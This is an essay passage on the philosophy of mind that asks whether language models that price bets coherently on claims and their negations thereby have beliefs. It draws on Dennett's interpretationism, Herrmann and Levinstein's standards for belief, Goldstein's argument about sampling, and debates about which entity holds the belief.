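Coherent prices would be some evidence that a model has beliefs, but the strength of that evidence depends on what a belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts two main approaches. Representationalists think that believing something requires a representation of it in the mind that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Dispositionalists and interpretationists think that belief depends on the pattern of what someone does and would do. In the entry's example, an alien named Rudolfo becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. On the second approach, he believes that tax returns are due in April, whatever is going on inside his head.

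### Belief as successful prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known statement of interpretationism in *True Believers* (1981). He describes a strategy for predicting what something will do. You treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. You start by assuming that it is perfectly rational, including that it holds no contradictory pair of beliefs, and assume less rationality when it makes mistakes. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the full sense.

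When the prices for both sides agree, an interpreter needs only one number to predict them. Suppose a model will pay up to 60 cents for a 1-dollar ticket on heavy rain at De Bilt. If it has a single belief of 0.60 and cares only about money, it should buy the opposite ticket at 35 cents and refuse it at 45. Each prediction could fail, so each success counts in favour of the belief. If the model would instead pay 55 cents for the opposite ticket, the interpreter needs a separate number for each side. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one hidden number predicts most of the best models' answers is the same kind of evidence, but broader because it includes practical decisions.

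Two prices are still a very small sample of behaviour. Dennett also points out that language can require more precision than a belief or desire has, as when someone orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Asking a model for a price to the nearest cent may have the same effect. An interpretationist should therefore worry less about two prices that add up to 1.03 instead of 1 than about whether one number predicts a wide range of the model's choices.

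### Four standards for belief in a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that a model's behaviour is enough to show that it has beliefs, partly because it can't really collect winnings from a bet. They propose looking inside the model instead, and set out four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

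| Standard | What it requires | What pricing both sides can add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Nothing, unless the researcher knows the outcomes |
| Coherence | It obeys the rules of probability and doesn't change with wording that keeps the same meaning | Additivity, and agreement between wordings |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Weak evidence, if prices add up on many subjects |
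| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | Whether the model bets in line with its stated probabilities |

Testing on negations can reveal flaws in a measure of belief that its accuracy on other statements would hide. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, using statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently learned to detect something that merely happened to coincide with truth on the original statements.

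Coherence is also not enough to show that a model has beliefs, since a model that priced tickets according to the plot of a novel could pass every test of additivity.

A model's bets are evidence that it uses some internal representation, but they don't show which one. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing a representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In their example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, and a researcher alters its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. A researcher could run the same test on prices by pushing the representation of heavy rain towards "true". If that representation is a belief, the price of a ticket on A should rise and the price of a ticket on not-A should fall by about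 as much. If both prices rise, the representation is probably a liking for the subject.

### Does the architecture rule out coherence?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the way language models produce text guarantees incoherent answers. The argument has four main premises:

1. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word.
2. It answers by taking the likeliest word or by drawing one at random according to these probabilities.
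3. In an ideally rational model, the probabilities respect meaning. For example, "yes" to "is A true?" is as likely as "no" to "is A not true?"
4. The model is unsure which answer to give about how likely something is, and its leading view has a probability below 0.5.

The table applies Goldstein's numbers to rainfall. The model divides its probability among three views, each of them coherent.

| | Probability of the view | 50 to 70 mm | More than 70 mm | More than 50 mm |
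|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Likeliest answer | | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Views 2 and 3 agree that the chance of more than 50 millimetres is 0.30, so together they outweigh view 1 on that question. The model therefore answers 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, although the first two should add up to the third. A trader can sell it the two narrow tickets for 70 cents and buy the wide one from it for 30 cents. The payouts cancel, so the model loses 40 cents. A person unsure which of the three views was right would average them and get coherent numbers.

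The proof needs three claims, so it doesn't carry over directly to a claim and its negation. By the third premise, a view that puts A at 0.30 puts not-A at 0.70 and has the same weight in both questions. A model that gives the most likely answer and writes each number as a single token will therefore give two numbers that add up to 1.

Random draws can still produce incoherent answers. For rainfall of 50 to 70 millimetres, the model might draw 0.30 for the claim and 0.90 for its negation, which sum to 1.20. Two independent draws come from the same view only 34% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09). But over many draws the answers average 0.21 and 0.79, which sum to 1. On Goldstein's assumptions, asking each question repeatedly and averaging the answers would therefore remove the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar found conflicts that averaging didn't remove, so those conflicts probably arose because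 the model's underlying probabilities weren't consistent with what the claims meant.

The fourth premise is doubtful for models that reason before they answer. Such a model can write out the three views, calculate 0.21, and then state 0.21 with near certainty. Goldstein thinks training discourages near-certain answers, because text about likelihoods varies as much as any other text and developers penalise extreme predictions to prevent overfitting. This argument is more convincing when the model answers a bare question immediately than when it states the result of a calculation it has just written out.

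Reasoning doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the model also samples its reasoning at random, and different reasoning can lead to different numbers. If the final numbers were as spread out as in the table, Goldstein's argument would apply to the whole process. But if one number came up 95% of the time, two independent runs would both give that number about 90% of the time. How often runs agree depends on the model and the question, not on the architecture alone. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before answering, nearly always repeated its answers in Andrews and Sarkar's test.

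Goldstein also argues that token probabilities explain a model's answers better than beliefs and desires do, whereas people's errors look like biases or noise on top of a basic rationality. In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) give a reason to doubt this. Nobody can feasibly predict a conversation from the underlying computation, but attributing mental states makes prediction quick. People still predict each other's choices from their beliefs, even though brain cells explain those choices in detail too.

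### Do rational norms apply to models?

A model whose prices fail to add up is irrational only if standards of rationality apply to it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is arational because no such standards apply to it. Carrying information isn't enough for these standards to apply, since tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife even though the snow doesn't know anything.

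Hofweber and colleagues take a belief to be a state that is defective if it is false. If you aren't a head chef, believing that you are is defective, but imagining it isn't. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text work properly if they predict text well, and the text people write is full of contradictions. Probabilities of 0.62 for A and 0.48 for not-A might reflect that text accurately, so Hofweber and colleagues would not call them irrational.

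They think this changes when developers train a model to be truthful, since its internal states can then acquire truth as their aim. An agent with that aim has a reason to be coherent, because incoherence always reduces accuracy, as described earlier. They acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe, which isn't always true. It is also hard to tell whether a truth-trained model that fails is being irrational or still reproducing contradictions from its earlier training. To separate these explanations, they propose training models from scratch on text whose coherence the researcher controls.

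Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's degree of belief. They ask "Is it the case that A?" and divide the total probability of answers that agree by the total probability of answers that agree or disagree. If the model gives 0.45 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.30 to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasions, its degree of belief is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. They deliberately leave additivity out of the definition, so a model with 0.62 for a claim and 0.48 for its negation still has two degrees of belief, though it ought not to hold them together. The philosopher Donald Davidson held a stricter view, that states that largely fail to cohere aren't beliefs at all. On that view, a large enough failure would count against the model having any beliefs.

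Another possibility is that models transmit other people's beliefs without having their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this kind of view bibliotechnism. They defend it against the objection that models write new text, but raise a different challenge. If the view is right, a model's prices may be coherent only because the people who wrote its training text knew that 60% on one side leaves 40% on the other.

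People violate additivity too, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Heath and Tversky's students paid too little for the two sides of unfamiliar questions, such as those about Beijing, but presumably still had opinions about them. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent enough for the idea of belief to be useful, and that models should face the same standard. Goldstein suggests that matching the human rate of coherent behaviour might be enough for belief on some theories. *Deflating Deflationism (2025)* examines the broader argument that fragile behaviour rules out mental states. The comparison with people is a good reason not to treat one failed test as proof that a model has no beliefs. It isn't a reason to credit models with beliefs, because the evidence that people have them comes from everything else they do.

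### Whose belief is it?

If a model prices A at 0.64 in one conversation and not-A at 0.46 in another, the total of 1.10 is incoherent only if the same believer set both prices. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He credits them with quasi-beliefs, a term that leaves open whether these are real beliefs. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that the other candidates for what we talk to are the model itself, the hardware running it, and a virtual instance of the model spread across machines.

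Goldstein similarly distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. The agent of the context can be coherent because it can see its earlier answers. But Goldstein asks whether we would say a person had rational beliefs if they bet coherently only when they remembered their previous bets.

Keeling and Street attribute beliefs to a character that the user and the model create together during a conversation. Jonathan Birch thinks this character is an illusion because different data centres might handle different steps of the conversation. He compares this to seeing a new doctor at every appointment, when the doctors share only the patient's notes. Keeling and Street reply that running copies of one model, unlike two doctors, are functionally identical.

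That answer also supports testing a model in separate conversations. The model starts both conversations in the same state, so its reply in the second is what it would have said if the researcher had asked that question first. If the model answers immediately, both prices come from that starting state, and a systematic conflict between them is a fault in that state.

Prices that don't add up are weaker evidence of incoherent beliefs if the model reasons before answering. It might recall wet Marches in one conversation and dry ones in the other, and so put the probability of heavy rain at 0.64 in the first and 0.54 in the second. It would then pay 64 cents for a $1 ticket on heavy rain in the first conversation and 46 cents for the opposite ticket in the second. Its belief is coherent within each conversation, and adding the two prices is like combining the forecasts of two different people.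 The model's owner would still lose 10 cents by paying both prices, because only one ticket pays out.

To separate these cases, a researcher could have the model reason about rainfall without mentioning a ticket, then copy the conversation and ask one copy to price A and the other to price not-A. Neither copy can see the other's answer. If the prices add up between the copies, but not between conversations in which the model reasoned separately, each line of reasoning produces its own coherent belief. If the wording of the question regularly steers the reasoning, so that a question about heavy rain leads the model to think of wet years, the model has a biased way of forming beliefs even if each conversation is coherent.

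A model's prices may also reflect the beliefs of a persona it is playing. A model playing a medieval astronomer might pay 95 cents for a ticket on the Sun going round the Earth and 5 cents for the opposite ticket. These prices are coherent, but they are evidence of what the character believes. The model's own beliefs should stay the same across roles that differ only in tastes. For instance, a cautious insurer and a keen gambler might name different prices for a ticket on rain, but their matching probabilities should agree if both are indifferent to ambiguity.

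### Passing without beliefs, and failing with them

A lookup table can pass the test by listing a price for each of 1,000 claims and one minus that price for each negation. A calculator that subtracts its input from 1 would also pass, as would the automated dealer in a prediction market. Interpretationists have some trouble excluding these systems, since Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is warm enough. *Dennett on Intentional Systems (2011)* notes that any object counts as a believer if we can usefully predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it.

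The interpretationist's best reply is that the table does too little to count as having beliefs. Someone who thinks heavy rain in March is 60% likely will also pay no more than 60 cents for a ticket on heavy rain in both March and April, and may clear the gutters. The table can't respond to anything it doesn't list, and we can predict its answers perfectly well by reading its entries. An impossibly large table that covered every conversation would defeat this reply. A strict dispositionalist would have to treat that table like Rudolfo, while a representationalist could deny that anything inside it functions as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

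A model that has beliefs can also fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Similarly, a model with beliefs of 0.60 and 0.40 that dislikes betting might take 10 cents off every ticket and pay 50 and 30 cents. But an interpreter free to assume enough tastes could explain any pair of prices, so an assumed dislike of betting has to predict something new, such as the same discount on other claims. Prices that add up can also mislead about an agent's beliefs, for example when it is betting on a flood that would make money more valuable to it.

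How prices change with new evidence is a better test than a single pair of prices. Suppose a researcher tells the model, in fresh conversations, that 30 millimetres of rain fell in the first week of March. If its belief in heavy rain rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the model that dislikes betting should now pay 65 cents for A and 15 cents for not-A, while the lookup table would return its old prices. The model's total stays at 80 cents because one price rises by as much as the other falls.
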